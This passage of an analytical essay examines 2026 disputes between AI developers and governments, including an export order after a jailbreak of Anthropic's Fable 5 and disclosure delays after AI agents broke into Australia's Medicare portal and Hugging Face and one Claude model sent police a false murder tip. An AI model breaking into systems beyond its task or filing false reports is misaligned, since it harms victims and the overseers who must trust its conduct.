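Anthropic's public version of its commitments is more specific. The company says it will give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It will also notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government testing, and work towards a common industry standard. Anthropic said these commitments include both existing work and new proposals but did not say which were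 which, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

The technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's 99% figure covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how well the model would resist others.

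Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations even after its licence requirement ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before expanding access to its other partners. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes this restriction as part of the settlement.

### GPT-5.6 and the customer list

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, a series of three models, the strongest of which is Sol. On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release the models first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026). The request came from the offices of Cairncross and the White House science adviser. Axios reported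 in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI described the process more mildly in public. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), it said that it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. The company presented the arrangement as voluntary. But *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* (Tom's Hardware) cites unnamed sources who say that Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval, even though OpenAI had agreed to the delay.

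The limited release began on 26 June and included about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders. OpenAI had agreed to it because it thought this was the surest way to release the model broadly within weeks. Altman posted that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

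His bet succeeded fairly quickly. CAISI tested the models while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released them publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The objection is correct about the formal rules, but it is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told his staff about officials approving individual customers.

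### Did Anthropic's crisis change OpenAI's terms?

The Fable 5 order probably influenced how OpenAI handled GPT-5.6. The day after the order, an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government before release. OpenAI's own results showed Sol roughly level with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability, so the company had reason to think the remark applied to GPT-5.6. It had also just seen Commerce take a rival's best product off the market in an afternoon.

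In the bargaining model, the order raised OpenAI's estimate of p, the government's chance of getting its way in a fight. Before 12 June a developer might have doubted that officials would use export controls against a chatbot, but afterwards it made sense to accept a short list of customers. A delay before launch is also less disruptive than a recall, which cuts off people who already rely on the model for their work.

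There are other explanations. The June executive order was already pushing developers towards early testing. OpenAI's stated reason for a phased release was that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a more capable model. OpenAI has also been more willing than Anthropic to accept government authority, so it might have agreed to a request anyway, though perhaps not to letting officials approve individual customers.

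Officials vetted both companies' customer lists, Anthropic's through an order and OpenAI's through a request. But only Anthropic had to go through a shutdown, and the government's written threat to reimpose controls applied only to it.

### Why the Friday talks failed

Missing information explains much of what happened. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from officials, so it could not judge whether they knew something worse. If they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access but did not mention it, Amodei spent the afternoon answering the wrong concern. Officials, in turn, had difficulty knowing whether to believe Anthropic, because any company would call a flaw in a three-day-old product minor, and they already felt that Anthropic had misled them about its Mythos partners.

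But both sides probably had the same report by Friday evening, since Anthropic had reviewed one that it believed to be the basis of the order. They disagreed about how much the report mattered, and the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak (Anthropic and its partners have since begun drafting one). The two sides then worked on the evidence together for two weeks before reaching a settlement. This fits the expectation that talks stall over claims only one side can check and resume once both have examined them.

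The deadline made the disagreement much harder to resolve. Ninety minutes is long enough to switch off a model but not to test a claim about it or train a new classifier, so Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the product. Amodei wanted time to investigate before taking the model down, but officials wanted it down first. A pause of two or three days with joint testing might have suited both. But the deadline does not explain why the talks of 15 June also failed. By then the models were off, so officials could wait, while Anthropic was losing business every day. In Rubinstein's model, that difference in patience favours the government.

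The order was poorly suited to the problem. Restricting access by nationality does not stop an American from misusing a jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block. Including Mythos makes more sense if officials were also worried about who was receiving it. Sources told Axios that haste and clashing personalities had led officials to issue a broad order when they needed a narrow one. But a complete shutdown was close to what officials had demanded on the phone, so they may not have regretted the order's reach. Its breadth did more to worsen the effects of the breakdown than to cause it.

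### Did the order work?

Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that "in just two weeks" the department had protected security while keeping America in the lead on AI. The department got the new classifier and Anthropic's promises within 18 days, and legislation would have taken far longer. The order also made the threat of export controls believable to other developers.

These gains are real, but their value depends on the disputed technical question. If the bypass really opened a route to Mythos-level hacking, closing it quickly mattered a great deal. If Anthropic is right, the government took a product away from a very large number of people to stop behaviour they could immediately get from other models. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security. Anthropic also had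 reasons to settle that were unrelated to the merits. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with Washington could have obstructed its planned stock-market flotation.

The public evidence is stronger for the charge that the order was arbitrary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says these legal grounds had never before been used to impose a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person. The law firm adds that Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which strengthens the doubts about the order's legal basis. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked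 whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the flaw, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. After the order was lifted, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was still unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The order seems to have been both arbitrary and effective. It is less clear whether officials could have won the same promises by making a formal request and giving Anthropic a week to answer. Anthropic was already sharing models with government testers and says it would have fixed the flaw. OpenAI accepted a request two weeks later, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which may have influenced its decision.

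## When the developer knows more: incidents caused by AI agents

In the Fable 5 dispute, both sides were probably soon arguing about the same report. Governments had less information when AI agents broke into other people's computers. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser. If an agent breaks into a system during a test, the developer has logs of what it did, but the victim may see an intruder it can't identify or may notice nothing. When the victim is a government agency, the government depends on the developer for much of the evidence about the attack.

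### How the victims found out

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what followed through almost 100 pages of official emails and messages, which the responsible minister released in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. (Some reports date the breach to 18 June, which is the US date, and so make the gap 84 days.)

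OpenAI sent the notice to a public inbox for security tips, where agency staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the incident as low impact. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September, so the government was slow too. Officials also wanted some control over publicity, and the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement".

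OpenAI's email said the company had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or kept its access. Eight days later, a ministerial briefing closely followed that assessment, while agency staff were still checking their own logs. OpenAI may well have been right. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

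Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, told users that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating a breach of its own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack.

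Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from the intrusion. According to Willison's dates, OpenAI did not know for almost all of that time that it had played a part in the attack.

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police then announced it shortly before Anthropic published its own report. The tip had gone to spam, so no detective followed it up, but The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable".

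| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim or government heard | Who made it public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Not stated | Not stated | Google, 18 September, after a newspaper asked | Associated Press |
| Agents try to break into a Canadian government site | 28 May and 9 June | Developer not confirmed | 28 September, from a research lab | The research lab, 28 September | Associated Press |
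| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | Information Age and Associated Press |
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | The victim detected it, and learned the culprit by 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July | Willison and The Record |
| Claude sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | The police, just before Anthropic's report of 9 October | CBS News |
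| Anthropic models break into three organisations | Not stated | By 30 July | Not stated | Anthropic, 30 July | Associated Press |
| Meta model breaks into one company | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Meta, 5 August | Associated Press |

Outside researchers and contractors can also discover incidents. In the Canadian case, the outside lab Transluce found signs of the attempts, though it could not confidently link them to OpenAI. The testing firm Irregular ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models got out, and its spokesperson traced Meta's case to a problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. When several developers share a contractor, one company's disclosure makes it harder for the others to stay silent.

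### Finding an incident and reporting it

In both cases where a government body was the victim and the dates are known, most of the delay came before the developer knew what had happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach, then at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to report it.

If a reporting law had required developers to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, Services Australia would have learned of the breach about 26 days sooner, but still eight weeks after it happened. The Philadelphia police would have found out only six days sooner.

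Finding incidents sooner is expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of records, with AI models doing much of the reading on about 7,000 dedicated chips. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and by early October the company had notified more than 100 organisations. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review old runs. So a developer's advantage is partly that it has access to the records, but it may not know what they contain until it pays to search them. If it expects punishment for what it finds, it has a reason not to search thoroughly.

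Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI waited after learning of the breach because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". His explanation is believable, since a hasty notice can be wrong and cause unnecessary alarm, but OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning in August and the details later. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman about a week before the notification, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is not publicly known whether Altman had heard about the breach by then.

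### What a developer gains and loses by telling

Disclosure can bring fines, lost contracts and lawsuits. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued the company. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

Investors may react badly as well. Anthropic had to describe its risks to them before its flotation, and Hindustan Times (2026) reports that this took up about 94 pages of the filing. Anthropic disclosed there that four models had reached real systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, and that one of them had accessed a person's private data. The newspaper calls these incidents previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had announced break-ins at three organisations in July, so at least part of this was already public. The flotation still succeeded, so investors apparently were not very concerned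 about incidents that had done little damage, though they might react differently to an agent that shut down a hospital.

The main benefit of reporting an incident is that officials are more likely to believe the developer next time. Officials doubted Anthropic's word on Fable 5 partly because of the earlier quarrel over its Mythos partners. A developer with a record of prompt and complete reports is more likely to get a few days for joint testing before officials act. Reporting also spares the developer the embarrassment of a journalist or former employee revealing the incident first.

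A developer can try to get the benefits of openness while limiting what outsiders see. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face attack, and they published 91 pages, compared with 37 in OpenAI's own report. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI restricted their analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the following week, when OpenAI worked out that it was responsible.

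### When harsher penalties reduce disclosure

Suppose a developer has found an incident that nobody else knows about. Let F be the penalty for the incident, including lost business, and q the chance that outsiders will discover it if the developer says nothing. Let K be the extra penalty for concealment, and B the value to the developer of being believed next time.

Reporting costs the developer F − B. Silence costs it q(F + K) on average, because it pays only if somebody finds out. It will therefore report if

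F − B < q(F + K), which is the same as K > ((1 − q)F − B) / q.

Raising F lowers the developer's payoff from reporting by the full increase, but lowers its payoff from silence by only a fraction q of that increase. The figures below are invented and use B = 4 throughout.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence if K = 0 | Extra penalty needed for concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
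| F = 10, q = 0.1 | 6 | 1 | More than 50 |
| Penalty doubled: F = 20, q = 0.1 | 16 | 2 | More than 140 |
| Better detection: F = 10, q = 0.5 | 6 | 5 | More than 2 |
| Reported incidents cost only 2, unreported ones still 10, q = 0.1 | −2 | 1 | None |

Doubling the penalty for an incident makes hiding it more attractive unless the government also raises the penalty for concealment, to a level it may never be able to collect. The AI researcher Toby Walsh has said of the developers that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants the people in charge to be criminally liable (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). Executives would take that threat seriously, but they also decide whether to report an incident, so criminal liability would have to be at least as severe for hiding one as for the incident itself.

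Better detection works well in the example because it raises a developer's expected loss from staying silent without raising its loss from being honest. Governments can improve detection by protecting whistleblowers, funding outside researchers and requiring companies to keep their logs.

Lower penalties for reported incidents also encourage disclosure, but they give developers less reason to prevent incidents. An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed a compromise called limited-use protection, described in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Under it, regulators could not impose penalties using information that a company had to report, but they could still investigate independently and punish what they found. How much deterrence this preserves depends on what regulators can find without the company's report, and in the Medicare case they might have found nothing.

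The formula also assumes that the developer has already found the incident. If the law penalises only the failure to report known incidents, a developer can avoid the penalty by not searching for them. A government could close this gap by requiring developers to search their test logs regularly, and by treating them as having concealed any incident that they missed but a reasonable search would have found.

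### What governments did

Australia went furthest, but its draft national AI standards already included a duty to report "rogue" incidents. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) covered the draft on 18 September, the day before the prime minister's office learned of the Medicare breach. The breach strengthened an existing plan, much as Wilkinson and colleagues would expect.

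At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised on behalf of OpenAI, and Altman declined to appear. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. They include considering both mandatory reporting within a set time and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It has not published the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

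It is still unclear whether Australia will get the balance of penalties right. One of the review's recommendations suggests protecting companies that report, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government's announcement of the new rules did not address it. The parliamentary committee raised limited-use protection again in its final report, published by early December. OpenAI has not been prosecuted. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

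*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules. It warned that voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute does not guarantee disclosure.

The US response was more scattered. The Senate held an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, the FTC held a wider one, and the White House issued a declaration on incident reporting in October. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the White House on its incidents involving American public bodies and notified each body. The European Commission could demand documents under the AI Act. Such inquiries may produce useful evidence, but they do not stop a developer from running further tests.

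### Why the June order came faster

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's warning. Australia took almost seven weeks after the Medicare breach became public to announce what it planned to legislate. Yet the agents had broken into real systems, while nobody has shown that the Fable 5 jailbreak harmed anyone.

Part of the explanation is that in June officials could shut off a product that was on sale, Fable 5, and they feared what its users might do next. The Medicare breach, however, had ended almost 12 weeks before Australia heard about it, and it involved an internal model, so restricting customers' access would have achieved nothing. An order to stop testing might have helped, but OpenAI was already pausing some of its own work.

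Officials also needed the developer's help. Australia's signals intelligence agency had to ask OpenAI what the agent had been doing, and arranged a call with the company's security team in San Francisco. The bargaining model predicts that officials in this position will settle sooner and for less. The Australian response fits that prediction, but it could have other causes. The Australian government has no equivalent of the export-control letter that US officials can send to an American developer, and it wants OpenAI and its competitors to invest in Australia.

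The US government had the power to act against OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack but held back. The administration's worse relations with Anthropic cannot fully explain this restraint, because Anthropic did not face another order like June's either when it disclosed its own break-ins on 30 July.

It is also not obvious that officials should have treated the agent incidents as more serious. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and a spam filter stopped the false murder tip. In June, officials were judging what a model might do in the wrong hands. But by that standard, the Hugging Face attack deserved at least as much urgency as a jailbreak, because it showed that models could carry out a serious intrusion without being asked.

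The source of the news probably mattered too. In June, officials heard from Amazon before they heard from Anthropic. After most of the agent incidents, the developer supplied the first full account, often with an apology and a list of fixes. Officials have less to demand if a company waits until it can offer all this, so even a company that never considers hiding an incident has a reason to report it late.

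## Why developers do not behave like states

Theories of crisis bargaining usually treat each side as a unitary actor, a party with one set of aims. The bargaining model does this by giving the developer a single cost of fighting. This simplification is useful, but a developer's founders, staff, investors and business partners may disagree about whether to fight. Some of them can leave, sell their shares or talk to the government themselves.

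### The single actor and its critics

Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, observed that most analysts explain a nation's action by finding a goal it would have served. He compared this to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. A viewer would assume that one player was following a plan, though several organisations might each be moving their own pieces by routine, or several players with different goals might be bargaining over every move. He called these three explanations Models I, II and III, and developed them in a 1969 article with the same title and the 1971 book *Essence of Decision*.

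The June order on Fable 5 is puzzling under Model I, because officials were worried about a jailbreak but restricted users by nationality. It is simple to explain under Model II. Commerce had export controls to work with, and its "deemed export" standard treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An office that uses this tool will produce an order about nationality, whatever the original problem was. Jimmy Goodrich, a specialist at the University of California, complained in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) that the order even stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

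A Model III analysis would examine who was bargaining inside the administration. Bessent led the administration's response to Mythos largely because he feared attacks on the financial system, according to Herrera and Nolan. The National Security Agency already wanted export controls, and Commerce had the power to impose them. The order gave all three something.

Explanations like these are easy to construct afterwards, because an analyst who can choose among enough agencies and personalities can explain almost anything. *Rethinking Allison's Models* credits Allison with making explicit the explanations that earlier studies had left implicit. But Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book does not explain the missile crisis. It therefore makes sense to start with the unitary model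 and add factions only when that model fails to explain something specific, such as the odd shape of the June order.

### How a divided side bargains

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described negotiation as a game played at two tables, where the negotiator faces the other side at one and his own side at the other. His win-set is the set of deals that his own side would accept if it had to say yes or no. His side can in effect reject a deal without voting, for example if a developer's engineers refuse to do the work it requires.

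In a hypothetical example, a government has an even chance of imposing its demand (p = 0.5) and would lose 0.1 by fighting. It will accept any deal in which the developer concedes at least 0.4 of the demand. Each group inside the developer will accept a concession of up to 0.5 plus whatever that group would lose in a fight.

| Who must agree | Most reluctant group's loss from a fight | Most the developer can concede | Possible deals | Midpoint |
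|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Investors and researchers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Investors, researchers and a founder who values making a stand | −0.2 | 0.3 | None | None |

If the two sides split the difference, the need to satisfy the researchers reduces the developer's concession from 0.6 to 0.45. The negotiator can truthfully say his own people would reject anything worse. But if he also has to satisfy a founder who sees some value in the fight itself, no deal is possible. More generally, Putnam argues that a narrower win-set helps a negotiator until it no longer overlaps with the other side's.

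A narrow win-set also makes promises less reliable. A negotiator may break a promise because his own side will not carry it out, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. A chief executive might sincerely promise officials a retrained model and then find that the researchers who could produce it have resigned. Officials would struggle to tell this from bad faith, and a chief executive who had changed his mind could blame the researchers.

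Internal division can make a deal easier when one faction already wants what the other side is demanding. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany, Japan and the United States each agreed to an economic policy that the others were demanding. Putnam argues that this was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted that policy.

He illustrates the logic with a vote, and the example can be adapted to a developer's staff. Suppose officials would accept either a delayed launch or a restricted customer list. Of the staff, 45% would accept only the delay, 45% only the restricted list, and 10% either one. Each option would then beat no deal by 55% to 45%, so the company could agree to either. If 90% would accept only the delay, the restricted list would fail, so a more united company could agree to fewer deals.

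Putnam first assumes that the negotiator has no views of his own and only wants a deal his side will accept, an assumption Putnam later relaxes. It fits a hired negotiator better than a founder such as Amodei, whose own convictions were part of the dispute with the Pentagon. The historian Milne (2011) also challenges Putnam's theory in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, using archival research on those talks.

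### Who controls a developer

Even the formal answer can be complicated, as Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company called Founder LLC, and public shareholders have the other 49.9% (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, and shares intended for strategic business partners generally carry no vote.

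Formal control of a developer may not be enough to direct it in a crisis. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, an arrangement Altman had helped design to protect the company from commercial pressure. But OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, wanted him back, as did venture capitalists and many employees who held valuable equity. Five days later he was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts.

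A government negotiating with OpenAI that week would have struggled to know whose promise counted. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it could not run the company without money and staff. The episode shows that people without a vote can overturn a decision if the company depends on them. It does not show that safety-minded directors always lose, because the board was removing a popular leader rather than refusing a deal.

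OpenAI's safety staff had less success in defending their position. Two of their leaders quit in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, said as he left that the company had put eye-catching products ahead of safety, and Altman agreed that it had more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic. Government officials who lose an argument may also resign, but they rarely take the same job in a rival government a few weeks later.

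### Amazon's conflicting interests

By June 2026 Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was selling access to Claude through its cloud business. It was also one of the first companies to use Mythos to look for flaws in its own software. Its spokesperson cited its many government customers when explaining why officials often "seek our counsel on potential security risks".

These interests conflicted once Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had reason to let Anthropic fix the flaw quietly because it was an investor, but it also had reason to warn the authorities because its cloud customers might be attacked. It told Anthropic about the flaw, and then Jassy told the White House.

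Jassy's motives are uncertain. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) says it is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at officials' request. Herrera and Nolan could not determine whether Jassy expected export controls to follow, although he almost certainly knew how bad relations between Anthropic and the administration were. Amazon had little further involvement once the two sides were negotiating.

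Amazon's stake in Anthropic probably made its warning more believable. Officials might dismiss a rival's complaint about Fable 5 as self-serving, but Amazon stood to lose money if the government acted on its report. This helps with a basic obstacle to bargaining, that each side has a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic could no longer control what officials learned about its product, and removing Amazon's voting rights would not have changed that.

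### What employees asked for

Employees organised quickly when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits. In late February, workers at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the evening before the Pentagon's deadline. The organisers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously. By March the letter had nearly 900 signatures, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

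The letter accused the Pentagon of dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in". This describes the Pentagon's outside option well. If staff at Google and OpenAI could have made their companies refuse, the Pentagon would have had fewer alternative suppliers and more reason to compromise with Anthropic.

Employees tried other methods as well:

- More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits as Anthropic's (The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*).
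- Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. They signed in a personal capacity.
- Workers at Amazon, Microsoft and other companies signed further letters, as HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reports.
- Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal.

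The campaign did not stop OpenAI from signing that deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, but it may have affected the terms. Altman had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that the company wanted its own security-cleared researchers to track how the military used its models. However, Altman might have wanted these safeguards even if there had been no letter.

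Employees' objections to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, changed what Google did for several years but did not deprive the Pentagon of the service. In 2018 the objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew its work on the programme. Amazon and Microsoft then took the work over, and in February 2025 Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance.

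The number of signatures is a poor guide to a letter's influence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has nearly 200,000 employees, so 160 signers are less than 0.1% of its workforce. But a few researchers who are hard to replace can matter more than thousands of other employees, particularly if they are willing to resign.

Employee pressure can also help officials. The letter "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,386 employees signed, concerned the speed of AI development. Employees who want to slow down give a government support inside the company if it wants to delay a launch, but they might resist a government that wanted a model sooner for military use.

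### What distinguishes a company from a state

| Feature of a developer | Effect on its threats | Effect on its promises | Effect on its secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is subject to another party's law | It can sue, but it must obey the final ruling | Courts can hold it to a contract | Regulators can demand its records |
| It has no armed force or territory | It can withhold work but cannot resist a seizure | It has few ways to punish a government that breaks its side of a deal | Police can search its offices and data centres |
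| Its staff can leave | Likely resignations make a refusal more believable | It may be unable to deliver what it promised | Former staff can inform rivals or reporters |
| Its assets can be sold | A new owner might abandon a refusal | A new owner might not honour informal promises | Potential buyers ask to see its records |
| It employs foreign nationals | An export order can stop part of its workforce | It may lose key staff if it promises to exclude foreigners | Officials may be unable to show them classified evidence |
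| It has a duty to investors | Officials may doubt that it will accept a long and costly fight | Directors have to justify expensive concessions | If listed, it must disclose major risks |

Commitment problems affect governments and developers unequally because their legal positions differ. A government can enforce a developer's written promises in court, but the developer has less protection if the government breaks its promises.

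Anthropic said that the June order covered its own foreign employees, so the US government could interrupt the company's research as well as its sales. This weakened any threat by the company to sit out a long dispute. States can rarely put this kind of pressure on each other, because a government cannot normally order a rival state's scientists to stop work.

A stock-market listing makes public some information that a state can keep classified, and this affects bargaining. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had paused training a new base model for more than a month to improve its protections against theft, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, Hindustan Times reports. Officials can learn from these warnings how much a delay would hurt the company.

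Anthropic has tried to limit how far investors or a new owner could change its commitments. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would still have to follow the provisions on that purpose if someone not bound by the company's mission obtained the trust's shares. In its prospectus, the company warns investors that it may give up profitable opportunities. These measures make a costly refusal more believable than it would be from an ordinary listed company, though they do not protect Anthropic from losing staff or customers.

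### Founder control

A company with powerful founders may be more united than a democracy. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, whereas four of Anthropic's seven founders can direct a majority of the shareholder votes. All seven have stayed since they started the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, where Musk alone holds most of the power. The unitary model may therefore fit SpaceX better than it fits the United States.

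This objection is right about formal decisions. Founders can accept or refuse a government's demand in an afternoon, and dissatisfied shareholders cannot outvote them. Since shareholders would often prefer to settle, founder control can make an open conflict with the government more likely.

A founder's control of the company also takes away a bargaining excuse. A president can say that the Senate would reject a deal, and officials on the other side can check by counting the votes. A founder has no such vote to cite, so he has to persuade them that he will not change his own mind. He still depends on people he cannot command, such as engineers with other job offers.

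### Divisions inside the government

The other objection is that states are hardly united themselves. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic while the Commerce Department was testing its models and other agencies were using them. Putnam wrote that we should treat "the state" as a plural noun. He cites research by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that top decision-makers were not unified in half of the international crises they studied.

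These divisions give a developer potential allies, but they also make officials' assurances less useful. Reuters reported that the June order came just as the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic was easing in parts of the government. Goodwill in one department did not protect the company from another. A developer therefore has to ask whether the official it is bargaining with can keep a promise, and officials have to ask the same about the developer.

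States and developers are both divided, but a developer's factions have more ways to leave. Its investors can sell their stakes and its researchers can move to a competitor, while the Treasury and the Pentagon cannot leave the US government. The president can also settle a dispute between departments, even if they are slow to obey. No one has similar authority over a developer's researchers, investors, cloud partners and customers. Officials who put more pressure on a chief executive may therefore get a signed deal but lose the people they need to carry it out.

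## Models of a race to deploy

A developer that agrees to delay a release has to guess what its competitors will do in the meantime. Economists and philosophers have built several formal models of this problem. These models help to identify the assumptions that lead to a race and the changes that would stop it, but they cannot forecast a particular release.

### Trading safety for speed

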